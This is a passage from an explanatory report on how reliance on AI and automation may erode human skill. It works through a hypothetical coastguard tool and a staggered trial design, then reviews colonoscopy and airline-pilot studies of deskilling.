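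How fast skills fade is less certain. Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day and a large loss after more than a year, though only three results covered the longest period. The loss did not grow steadily in between. It was about −1.0 after one to seven days but −0.65 after one to three months, probably because researchers studied different tasks over different periods. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covered training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear link with time. The much larger *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) found that losses grew with time. It estimated that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half their gain in speed after 13 months. It covered only skills that involve movement, so a coastguard can't assume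 the same rate for reading tracks.

All these figures describe people who stopped using a skill altogether, but a watch officer with the tool still sees tracks every day. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people can lose one part of a task while they go on practising the rest. They cite research by Casner and colleagues, who found that airline pilots who had flown mostly on autopilot were rusty at hand-flying but had largely kept the skill, while they had become much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position and dealing with instrument failures. By analogy, an officer would still handle the radio well but might struggle to judge whether a drifting yacht was in trouble. Macnamara and colleagues offer their argument as a hypothesis, and they knew of no research then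 on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

### Missing feedback, less effort and skills that never form

An officer can look at every track and still learn little. Bainbridge observed that operators' knowledge of a process develops only when they use it and see whether it worked. Suppose the tool flags a yacht, the officer launches the lifeboat, and the crew find the yacht sinking. She learns that the tool was right, but not whether she would have recognised the emergency herself, because she made no judgement for the outcome to confirm or correct. If she had written down her own view before the flag appeared, the rescue would have shown her whether it was right.

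An officer's scores can also fall because she stops trying, even if she still knows how to read a track. People who expect help may give up sooner when they lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that participants who had lost an AI's help solved fewer fraction problems than a control group and skipped more.

A recruit who has used the tool since her first watch may never have learned to read a track at all. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Medical writers now call this failure to learn never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from deskilling and from mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from an AI's errors. A recruit who believed the tool's false alarms might learn to mistake a trawler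 hauling its nets for a vessel in distress, and would keep doing so with the tool switched off.

Never-skilling can affect experienced people too. A clinician with decades of practice may have seen few cases of a particular disease, and an officer who transfers to a new coast has to learn its tides and fishing grounds. If the tool accounts for them from her first day there, her years of service elsewhere won't help much during an outage.

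Macnamara and colleagues expect trainees with a good AI to improve faster than trainees without one, but to do worse once the AI is gone. A coastguard that promoted recruits on the scores they earned with the AI could put the least prepared recruits in charge of a watch.

### Four effects after six months

To separate the tool's immediate effect on officers from the effect of months of use, testers need to compare officers with different histories of using it. Suppose that after six months the coastguard tests four groups on equally difficult tracks.

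| Over the past six months | Today | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Without the tool | 76% |
| Without the tool | With the tool | 86% |
| With the tool | With the tool | 88% |
| With the tool | Without the tool | 71% |

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects that compare such groups. In a simplified version of their notation, Y(past, today) is a group's score, where 1 means the group had the tool and 0 means it didn't. So Y(0, 1) is the 86% scored by officers using the tool for the first time.

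| Effect | What it measures | Formula | Coastguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Having the tool throughout, compared with never having it | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 88 − 76 = +12 |
| Immediate, δ | Using the tool for the first time | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 86 − 76 = +10 |
| Habituation, Δ | Being used to the tool, compared with being new to it | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 88 − 86 = +2 |
| Skilling, λ | Losing the tool after using it, compared with never having it | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 71 − 76 = −5 |

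The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the score of the first-time users cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = τ

For the coastguard, the sum is 10 + 2 = 12 points. It excludes the skilling effect, because that effect applies when habitual users have to work without the tool. A trial that compared only officers who always had the tool with officers who never had it would show the 12-point gain but not the 5-point loss.

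The breakdown can also guide improvements. If the habitual users had scored 82%, the tool would still have a global effect of +6, but the habituation effect would be −4, meaning that part of the original benefit had worn off. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining then, or showing the output only where it is most likely to help. If the tool harmed officers at first and helped them later, Wang and Baiocchi would recommend realistic training before live use or an interface that is easier to learn. Testers can't tell why behaviour changed just from whether the effects are positive or negative. Officers might have come to follow the tool too readily or to ignore it, and testers would need interviews or the reliance measures described earlier to find out which.

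The global effect can also change for reasons unrelated to habituation. Suppose the tool raised scores by 9 points on the first day and by 12 after six months. Habituation accounts for 2 of the 3 extra points. The other point comes from the immediate effect, which rose from 9 to 10, perhaps because the winter's tracks were harder to read without help.

When the tool fails, the accuracy of officers who are used to it drops 17 points, from 88% to 71%. Colleagues who never had the tool score 76%, so 12 of those points are the help it had been giving, and the other 5 are how far the officers fall below those colleagues. The tool still raises average accuracy unless it is out of action more than about 70% of the time (12 ÷ 17). This calculation treats all nights alike. If the tool tends to fail in storms, when officers are most likely to be dealing with real emergencies, the 5-point loss could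 lead to more deaths than the average implies.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Testing the same officers before they receive the tool and after it is withdrawn can understate the skill they lose, because people usually improve with experience. If a coastguard's officers scored 74% unaided at the start and 71% at the end, they would appear to have lost 3 percentage points. But if officers who never had the tool improved from 74% to 76% over the same six months, the skilling effect would be −5 points, which is the 3-point drop plus the 2-point gain the officers with the tool missed.

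| | Start | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 74% | 76% | +2 |
| Had the tool, then lost it | 74% | 71% | −3 |
| Difference | 0 | −5 | −5 |

If the tracks were equally difficult at both times, 3 of the 5 points are a fall below the officers' own starting level, and the other 2 are learning they missed. With recruits, the whole effect could be missed learning. If recruits with the tool rose from 50% to 60%, the result would look like a success unless the coastguard compared them with recruits without the tool, who had reached 70%.

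A before-and-after comparison can also suggest a loss of skill where there was none. If the second test happened to use harder tracks, scores would fall for all officers, including those who never had the tool. Including a randomised group of officers without the tool would therefore reveal the problem. An observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which did much to raise concern about deskilling among doctors, had no such randomised group.

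Skill loss is also harder to measure when people choose whether to use the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could request help from an AI. Afterwards, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for help, so the paper uses a statistical model to separate initial ability from change in skill. A coastguard can avoid much of this problem by assigning the tool at random.

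### Starting and stopping at staggered times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some operators always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and some have it from the beginning and stop at staggered times. Medical researchers already use stepped wedge trials, in which hospitals adopt a treatment one after another. The second wedge, made up of the operators who stop, makes it possible to measure the skilling effect.

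A four-month version for 200 officers would look like this.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | 30 |
| Start in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 24 |
| Start in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 25 |
| Start in month 4 | – | – | – | AI | 29 |
| Stop in month 2 | AI | – | – | – | 17 |
| Stop in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 18 |
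| Stop in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 21 |

In month 4, the coastguard measures the skilling effect by comparing the 21 officers who have just stopped using the tool with the 36 who have never used it. It measures the immediate effect by comparing the 29 who have just started with the same 36. It measures habituation by comparing the officers who have always had the tool with those who have just started, and the global effect by comparing the officers who have always had it with those who never have.

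Officers can be part of more than one comparison during the trial. In month 3, those due to start using the tool in month 4 have not yet used it, so they count with the "never" group. Those due to stop in month 4 still count with the "always" group.

The group sizes in the table come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, rounded to whole officers. The formula is minimax, meaning that it minimises the error in the worst mathematically possible case. This error is the sum of the squared errors in all four effects over all the months after the first. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects use it as the comparison. The groups that stop are the smallest because each serves as a newly stopped group only in estimating the skilling effect. A coastguard that cared mainly about skill loss would want more officers in those groups than the formula gives.

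Wang and Baiocchi assume for simplicity that each person makes one decision at each step. A watch officer makes hundreds in a month, and by the fourth week she is no longer new to working with the tool or without it. The coastguard should therefore estimate the immediate and skilling effects from the first tracks after each change. The later tracks are still useful for measuring recovery. If officers who stopped using the tool in month 2 have caught up with the "never" group by month 4, the loss was temporary, and the coastguard knows roughly how long recovery takes.

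Measuring four effects leaves fewer officers for each one. In month 2, 159 of the 200 officers contribute to the global effect, but by month 4 only 66 do. A coastguard interested only in the global effect would do better to split its officers into two permanent groups. A coastguard interested only in the skilling effect could do the same and then switch the tool off for everyone in the final week, although it wouldn't learn when the loss of skill began.

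### Why randomising each case gives the wrong answer

Testers often find it easier to randomise cases than people, so that every officer sees the tool's output on a random half of her tracks. Differences between officers then largely cancel out, because each officer judges tracks both with and without the output. This works only if seeing the output on one track doesn't affect how an officer judges the next.

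Suppose half the exposure produces half of each change in the coastguard example. Officers would score 73.5% on tracks without the tool, having lost half of the 5 points, and 87% on tracks with it, having gained half of the 2 points from habituation. The trial would show a benefit of 13.5 points when the global effect is 12, partly because the tool had made officers worse at working without it.

The estimate is wrong whenever people change how they use the AI, even if they lose no skill. Wang and Baiocchi calculated the error for three simple patterns of behaviour. The table applies their formulas to a long trial in which operators see the output on half of their cases and the AI is right 90% of the time. All three formulas share a parameter for the strength of the behavioural change, which the table sets at 0.2.

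| How behaviour changes with exposure | Error in the estimated global effect |
|---|---|
| Automation bias: people agree with the AI more and more | 8 points too low |
| Alert fatigue: people agree less after seeing it make mistakes | 0.8 points too high |
| Calibrated reliance: people agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong | 10 points too low |

For automation bias, the error in a long trial is:

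−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × β

Here p is the share of cases with the AI, a is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing with it. If a is 90%, people who agree with the AI on a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, and people who disagree are right 10% of the time. Each extra point of agreement then adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so if β is 20 points, full exposure adds 16. If operators in a trial see the AI on only half of their cases, their agreement rises by half as much, and the trial misses 8 of those 16 points. In this model, growing automation bias raises average accuracy even though more of the AI's errors get through.

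The error for alert fatigue is small because an AI that is wrong 10% of the time gives people few mistakes to react to. The formula also assumes that people find out quickly when the AI is wrong, but watch officers often don't.

The double wedge design avoids these biases, but its estimates vary more by chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately overall than randomising cases did, even when the behavioural change was as strong as in the table. With half that change it needed about 830, and with a quarter about 3,700. A small trial that needs only the global effect may therefore do better to randomise cases and accept some bias. But it would have no straightforward way to estimate the skilling effect, because none of its officers would have gone without the tool from the start.

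### What past trials measured

Most trials have not looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every one, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or carried over after its removal. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 52 trials, and two trials used a stepped wedge, in which people start using the algorithm at staggered times.

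Few of the trials could have provided much evidence about skill loss anyway. The median trial had 89 decision-makers who each made 28 decisions, probably too few for a professional's skill to fade. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The absence of reported deskilling in this literature is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

The 19% is approximate. Wang and Baiocchi used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to find and screen papers, and one person checked what it extracted. She corrected its answer about repeated exposure for 36 trials, changing 22 from "no" to "yes" and 14 to "no". Nobody did the same check on the papers Elicit screened out.

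### Where the double wedge design fits badly

The design requires the algorithm to stay the same throughout the trial. If the coastguard updated its tool in month 3, officers who started before and after the update would have used different tools, and testers could mistake the update's effect for habituation. A coastguard can usually postpone an update for a few months, unless the update repairs a dangerous fault. Chatbots are harder to keep constant because their answers depend on what the user types and may adapt to the user over time.

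It also assumes that the AI recommends one option and the operator makes a discrete decision, such as whether to launch a lifeboat. Advising an officer throughout an all-night search fits this assumption less easily, because each choice the officer makes changes the situation for the next one.

Another difficulty is that an officer who has the tool may mention its flags to a colleague in the same watch room who doesn't, or teach her to distrust it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising whole sites in such cases. The number of stations then matters more than the number of officers. The four-month trial needs eight groups, so a coastguard with ten stations would have little more than one per group, and a station's peculiarities would look like effects of the tool.

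A longer trial also needs more groups, two for each extra month. The design does not estimate what happens after the trial ends, and extending the results to years of use would require strong assumptions about how the effects develop. A loss of skill that develops over five years could be undetectable after four months. When planning the test programme, a coastguard would set the number of officers according to the size of the loss it wants to detect.

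Some officers must also work without a tool that might save lives, or lose one they are used to. The coastguard can reduce the risk by measuring the skilling effect on old tracks in a simulator, where a missed yacht harms nobody. On live watches, it can run the tool for officers who don't have it and store the outputs without showing them, so that testers know which of the tool's errors those officers would have faced.

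### Lost skill or less effort

A skilling effect of −5 could mean that officers have forgotten how to read a track, or that they still know how but don't make the effort because they expect the tool to be back tomorrow. The remedy depends on which it is. Practice restores a lost skill, whereas an officer who could do the task if she tried needs a reason to try, such as a clear warning that the tool has failed.

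Three more tests can help separate these explanations. The most direct test of effort is to offer a random half of the officers in each group a bonus for accuracy.

| | Never had the tool | Just lost the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 76% | 71% | −5 |
| Bonus, if the cause is less effort | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| Bonus, if the cause is lost skill | 78% | 73% | −5 |

The officers who never had the tool need the bonus too, because most people do slightly better when a test pays. If the difference between the groups nearly disappears, the officers who lost the tool still had the skill. If it stays the same, lost skill is the more likely cause, though the bonus may have been too small to motivate anyone. Testers can check by recording which evidence the officers opened. Officers who study the chart as carefully as the "never" group and still misread it lack the skill.

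A delayed retest can identify a temporary disturbance. Researchers who study how people learn movements also retest hours or days after practice to measure what has lasted. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy* explains that a test straight after practice may reflect passing influences. The coastguard could retest both groups after a week's leave. Lost skill is unlikely to return without practice, so if the difference shrinks from −5 to −1, the sudden change had probably unsettled the officers. A difference that persists does not prove that they lost skill, because low effort can also persist.

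A short period of practice shows how much of the skill remains. Officers might judge 30 tracks without the tool and learn the right answer after each. If they return to the level of the "never" group within those 30 tracks, when recruits need several hundred to reach it, they had probably grown rusty rather than lost the skill. Testers need to score an unaided test before practice begins. Otherwise they can't separate what officers had kept from what they have just relearned, a problem that *Procedural skill retention and decay* also raises. Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the memory was intact. In the experiments reported in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, the kind of learning that helped people relearn quickly was different from the kind that lasted. The practice test still shows the coastguard how long it would need to get its officers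 ready for a long outage.

The test can make officers who used the tool look less skilled than they are, because removing it may leave them with an unfamiliar screen, while the "never" group has used the plain one for months. Arthur and colleagues found much larger losses when the later test's conditions differed from those of training (−2.07 against −0.94), although only four results involved different conditions. Removing only the flags and keeping the layout the same would reduce this problem.

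Testers should also avoid withdrawing the tool in the middle of a watch. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An officer who takes over suddenly lacks that feel, however skilled she is. If she scores 71% after a sudden withdrawal and 75% after half an hour to study the chart, most of the apparent loss of skill is a loss of situation awareness.

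One careless participant can also distort a small group's results. In the logic-puzzle study, a participant who disliked the experiment answered randomly throughout. If one of the 21 officers who stop using the tool in month 4 did the same on yes-or-no questions, her score of about 50% would lower the group's average by about a point, a fifth of the effect the coastguard is trying to measure. Testers should decide in advance how to identify such people from their behaviour before the trial. Removing everyone who made little effort after losing the tool would remove part of the effect.

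If the loss turns out to be one of skill, the coastguard could try what Bainbridge suggested, which was to give operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The coastguard can test her remedy the same way it tests the tool, by randomly assigning half of the officers who have the tool to spend the first 20 minutes of each watch without it. After six months, it would switch the tool off for everyone and compare both halves with the officers who never had it.

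## Evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals

Evidence of skill loss is most convincing when researchers test people without the automation, follow the same people over time, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. None of the main studies of experts includes a comparison with such colleagues. Researchers who study doctors and pilots often start when the automation is already in use and have to rely on clinic records or a few volunteers, whereas a coastguard can plan its trial before the tool arrives.

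### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate to judge how well a doctor searches. AI for colonoscopy marks suspected growths on the live video, and the doctor decides what each one is.

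In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The main analysis covered only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

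Accounts of the study differ on why some patients had AI and others did not. The clinics were part of ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening that allocated the software by date, with the processor switching on automatically on some days and staying off on others. The patients whom Budzyń and colleagues studied had come for diagnosis rather than screening, but they got whichever setting applied that day. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, objects that the paper does not make clear whether random allocation covered all the later patients without AI. Even if it did, the 6-point fall compares patients who came before the software arrived with patients who came after, and they were not randomly assigned to those two groups.

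The doctors were still using AI on other days, although Budzyń and two co-authors later wrote that detection fell once it was withdrawn. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, gives a slightly different figure for the later detection rate, 22.1%, perhaps from an earlier version of the analysis.

The doctors had not used the AI for long. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. In the remaining weeks, the 19 doctors performed 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 each. So few assisted procedures seem unlikely to have erased a skill practised for decades. Reduced effort is a more plausible cause, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who grow used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment with mammograms in which physicians detected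 less when they expected AI support. But we cannot tell lost skill from reduced effort using clinic records alone, because nobody offered these doctors a bonus for accuracy or retested them after a break.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was 2.9 points higher than their unaided rate after the software arrived, but no higher than their rate before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of colonoscopy AI because the doctors had become worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison. This bias arises when testers randomise cases instead of people. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had also been using it at other times.

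### Reasons to doubt the Polish result

Zhou's main concern is that the patients seen after the software was introduced differed from those seen before. The later patients were younger (a median age of 59, against 62), and more of them were men (45%, against 38%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so the two changes have opposite effects, and adjusting for them barely changed the result.

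An increase in patients from the waiting list was harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine more of these patients. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records do not show. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of all the patients examined without AI.

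The paper also does not report withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors who hurry tend to find less. Shorter withdrawal times would suggest that the fall in detection came from haste or reduced effort, while unchanged times would suggest that the doctors looked for as long as before but saw less.

The fall was also very uneven across the clinics.

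| Clinic | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression does not easily explain the average fall, since nobody chose the clinics for their high rates. But clinic 3 accounts for a large part of that fall. Without that clinic, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

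The rate also fell much further among the five women doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 men (from 25.2% to 22.4%). The 19 doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each after the software arrived, so unusually low rates that winter among a few of them could account for much of the result.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that some critics expect real skill loss to show in the study's other measures as well, and object that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions declined significantly. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, a drop of about a fifth, similar to the drop in the ADR. The count varies much more from patient to patient, so a fall of the same proportion is harder to tell from chance.

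A better argument is that doctors may have overlooked only minor growths. Their detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of a fifth in their detection too.

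In a letter that shares the paper's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it as skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This could be worthwhile if the other parts improved, but the study did not measure most of them, and the outcomes it did measure showed no clear gain.

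The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their published reply to the letters, where they called the study hypothesis-generating and said the field needs better clinical studies to find out whether the effect is real. The reply does not address withdrawal times or the change in patients, which the original paper lists among its limitations.

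### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry already collects this figure, which doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

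| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The trial is therefore evidence against a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The confidence interval for their rate after removal runs from about 23% to 31%, and the low end is five points below their starting rate.

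Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If working with AI makes doctors search less carefully for a while and the effect then fades, detection would fall in Poland and recover in Norway. The experienced Norwegians had time to recover, because their colonoscopies without AI came an average of about four months after those with it. But the published comparison covers the whole third phase, so it can't show whether detection dipped in the first weeks and then recovered.

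The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid the software little attention. Their detection rate did not rise while they used it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors can be less enthusiastic about such tools. Some doctors found the alert sound disturbing. A doctor who ignores the software's marks goes on searching as before, so removing the software changes very little. Testers who find no loss of skill should therefore check how much people relied on the tool.

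A steady rate is harder to interpret for the less experienced doctors. They performed the third-phase colonoscopies about 17 months after those in the first phase, and would probably have improved anyway. Their third-phase patients were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, which made polyps more likely. Because there was no comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI, the results can't show whether using it reduced how much they learned. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later performance among doctors in Poland who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

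Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Pedersen and colleagues describe three of the six experienced doctors as having lost skill and three as having gained it. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. However, with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, chance can move a doctor's rate by about 12 percentage points. Even these two changes could be due to chance, so a clinic should not use such figures to decide which doctors have lost skill.

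### Three years with AI in half the rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors with high detection rates kept their improvement when they worked without it. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal.

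Doctors at the centre worked both with and without AI, so the study could not show how they would have developed if they had never used it. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to affect the result.

The patients with and without AI may not have been comparable either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% of those with it, and suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that there were only 47 cancers in all, and that those in the group without AI averaged about 2 cm in diameter, a size doctors would hardly need software to see. The team thinks hidden differences between the patients are a more likely cause. This is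 sensible, but differences large enough to more than double the cancer rate could also have distorted the adenoma rates behind the reassuring result.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Automation has been used in airliners for much longer than in colonoscopy. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a route the pilots enter in advance. All the pilots had learned to fly without one.

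The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot and the steering guidance both switched off. With both off, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities during arrival. They had more trouble with partial automation. After abandoning a landing, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they had steering guidance and an automatic throttle, compared with 2 of 32 when they had neither.

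The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of their position and work out the next step themselves. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon, the older method they had to use in this part of the test.

| Error when navigating without the flight computer | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Could not tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
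| Misjudged the point for abandoning a landing by at least 2 nautical miles | 7 of 16 |
| Did not fly the published heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. The serious errors occurred when pilots stopped consulting the chart, checking where they were and planning what to do next. Forgetting the controls was not the main problem, since nearly all the pilots could operate the beacon equipment.

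The researchers also made instruments fail with the usual warnings switched off. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many could not identify the fault. When one heading indicator was wrong, ten pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit, and nine diagnosed the problem. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots triggered it at least four times. A coastguard should therefore test whether officers can both notice and diagnose a fault in the tool.

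Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the navigation exercise made more errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who closely follow what the flight computer is doing may keep their skills, while those who enter the route and stop paying attention lose them. The correlation fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because inattentive pilots might navigate badly even if they had never used a flight computer.

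Casner and colleagues tested each of the 16 pilots only once, so they could not measure skill loss directly. Nobody knows how well the pilots navigated when they last did it regularly. The pilots were also flying into an unfamiliar airport, with a copilot told not to offer advice. The airspeed failure would have been difficult for anyone, since no cockpit instrument showed the true speed.

Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did include an earlier test. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their aircraft-handling skill but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations. Because they had stopped flying altogether, the experiment measured the effect of disuse rather than automation. But the same skills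 proved fragile in both studies, which makes the pattern more credible than either study would alone.

Flying rules in the United States reflect this difference. Pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone when they can navigate by sight. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which relies more on the fragile skills.

Casner and colleagues also found some rustiness in pilots' handling skills, as did an earlier study of airline pilots by Ebbatson and colleagues. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that automation has diminished pilots' manual skills.

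The Polish colonoscopies show a broadly similar division. After the software arrived, the doctors could still steer the instrument, failing to complete the examination in only 8 of 648 patients, compared with 4 of 795 before, but they got worse at noticing adenomas. A single overall score could hide this difference, so testers should score each part of an unaided task separately.

### The missing comparison group

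The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only the Polish study. The table compares that study's design with those of the other studies.

| Study | Some people never had the automation | Researchers tested unaided work | Researchers followed the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clinics | No | Yes, between days with AI | Yes, for about six months |
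| Norwegian clinics | No | Yes, after removing the AI | Yes, through three phases |
| Japanese centre | No | Yes, in rooms without AI | Yes, for three years |
| Boeing 747 pilots | No | Yes | No, one test only |

None of these studies can therefore estimate how much using AI affects skill. The fall in adenoma detection in the Polish study could overstate the effect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. It could also understate the effect, because doctors still did half of their work without AI and had used it only for a short time. The Norwegian and Japanese studies could have missed a loss of skill that ordinary learning made up for.

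The evidence shows at most that experts can do worse without their automation, particularly at noticing, tracking and diagnosing. It does not show how often this happens or how much of it is due to lost skill. It also does not show that long experience protects people, since the Polish doctors had decades of experience and so, judging by their flying hours, did many of the pilots.

A study that could settle the question for colonoscopy would have to be large. Suppose researchers gave AI to half of a group of doctors and measured everyone's unaided detection rate before and several months after. Suppose the true rate fell by 6 percentage points from 28.4% among the doctors with AI and stayed the same among the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 1,700 unaided colonoscopies from each half at each time, or nearly 7,000 in total. Variation between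 doctors would raise the number further. Pedersen and colleagues collected 5,013 colonoscopies in more than three years, and a third of those were with AI. Simulators and stored videos would make such a study much easier because every doctor could examine the same cases, but doctors might search a video more carefully than they would search during a busy day in the clinic.

### Whether practice restores the skill

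Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work without AI to preserve doctors' ability to detect adenomas unaided. The advice is reasonable, but none of the studies tested it, and the Polish result gives some reason to doubt it. Nearly half of the colonoscopies analysed after the software arrived were done without AI, which is far more unaided practice than 20 minutes at the start of each watch. If the fall in detection was real, it happened despite that practice. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, but their detection did not fall, so the two studies conflict on whether such practice preserves skill.

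One possible explanation is that the Polish doctors got little real practice from the procedures they did without AI. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she learns little from doing another unaided procedure. Practising on recorded colonoscopies, with the right answers given afterwards, would provide the feedback she lacks in the clinic. A trial could assign doctors to ordinary work without AI, to recordings with answers, or to neither, and compare how well they detect adenomas unaided some months later.

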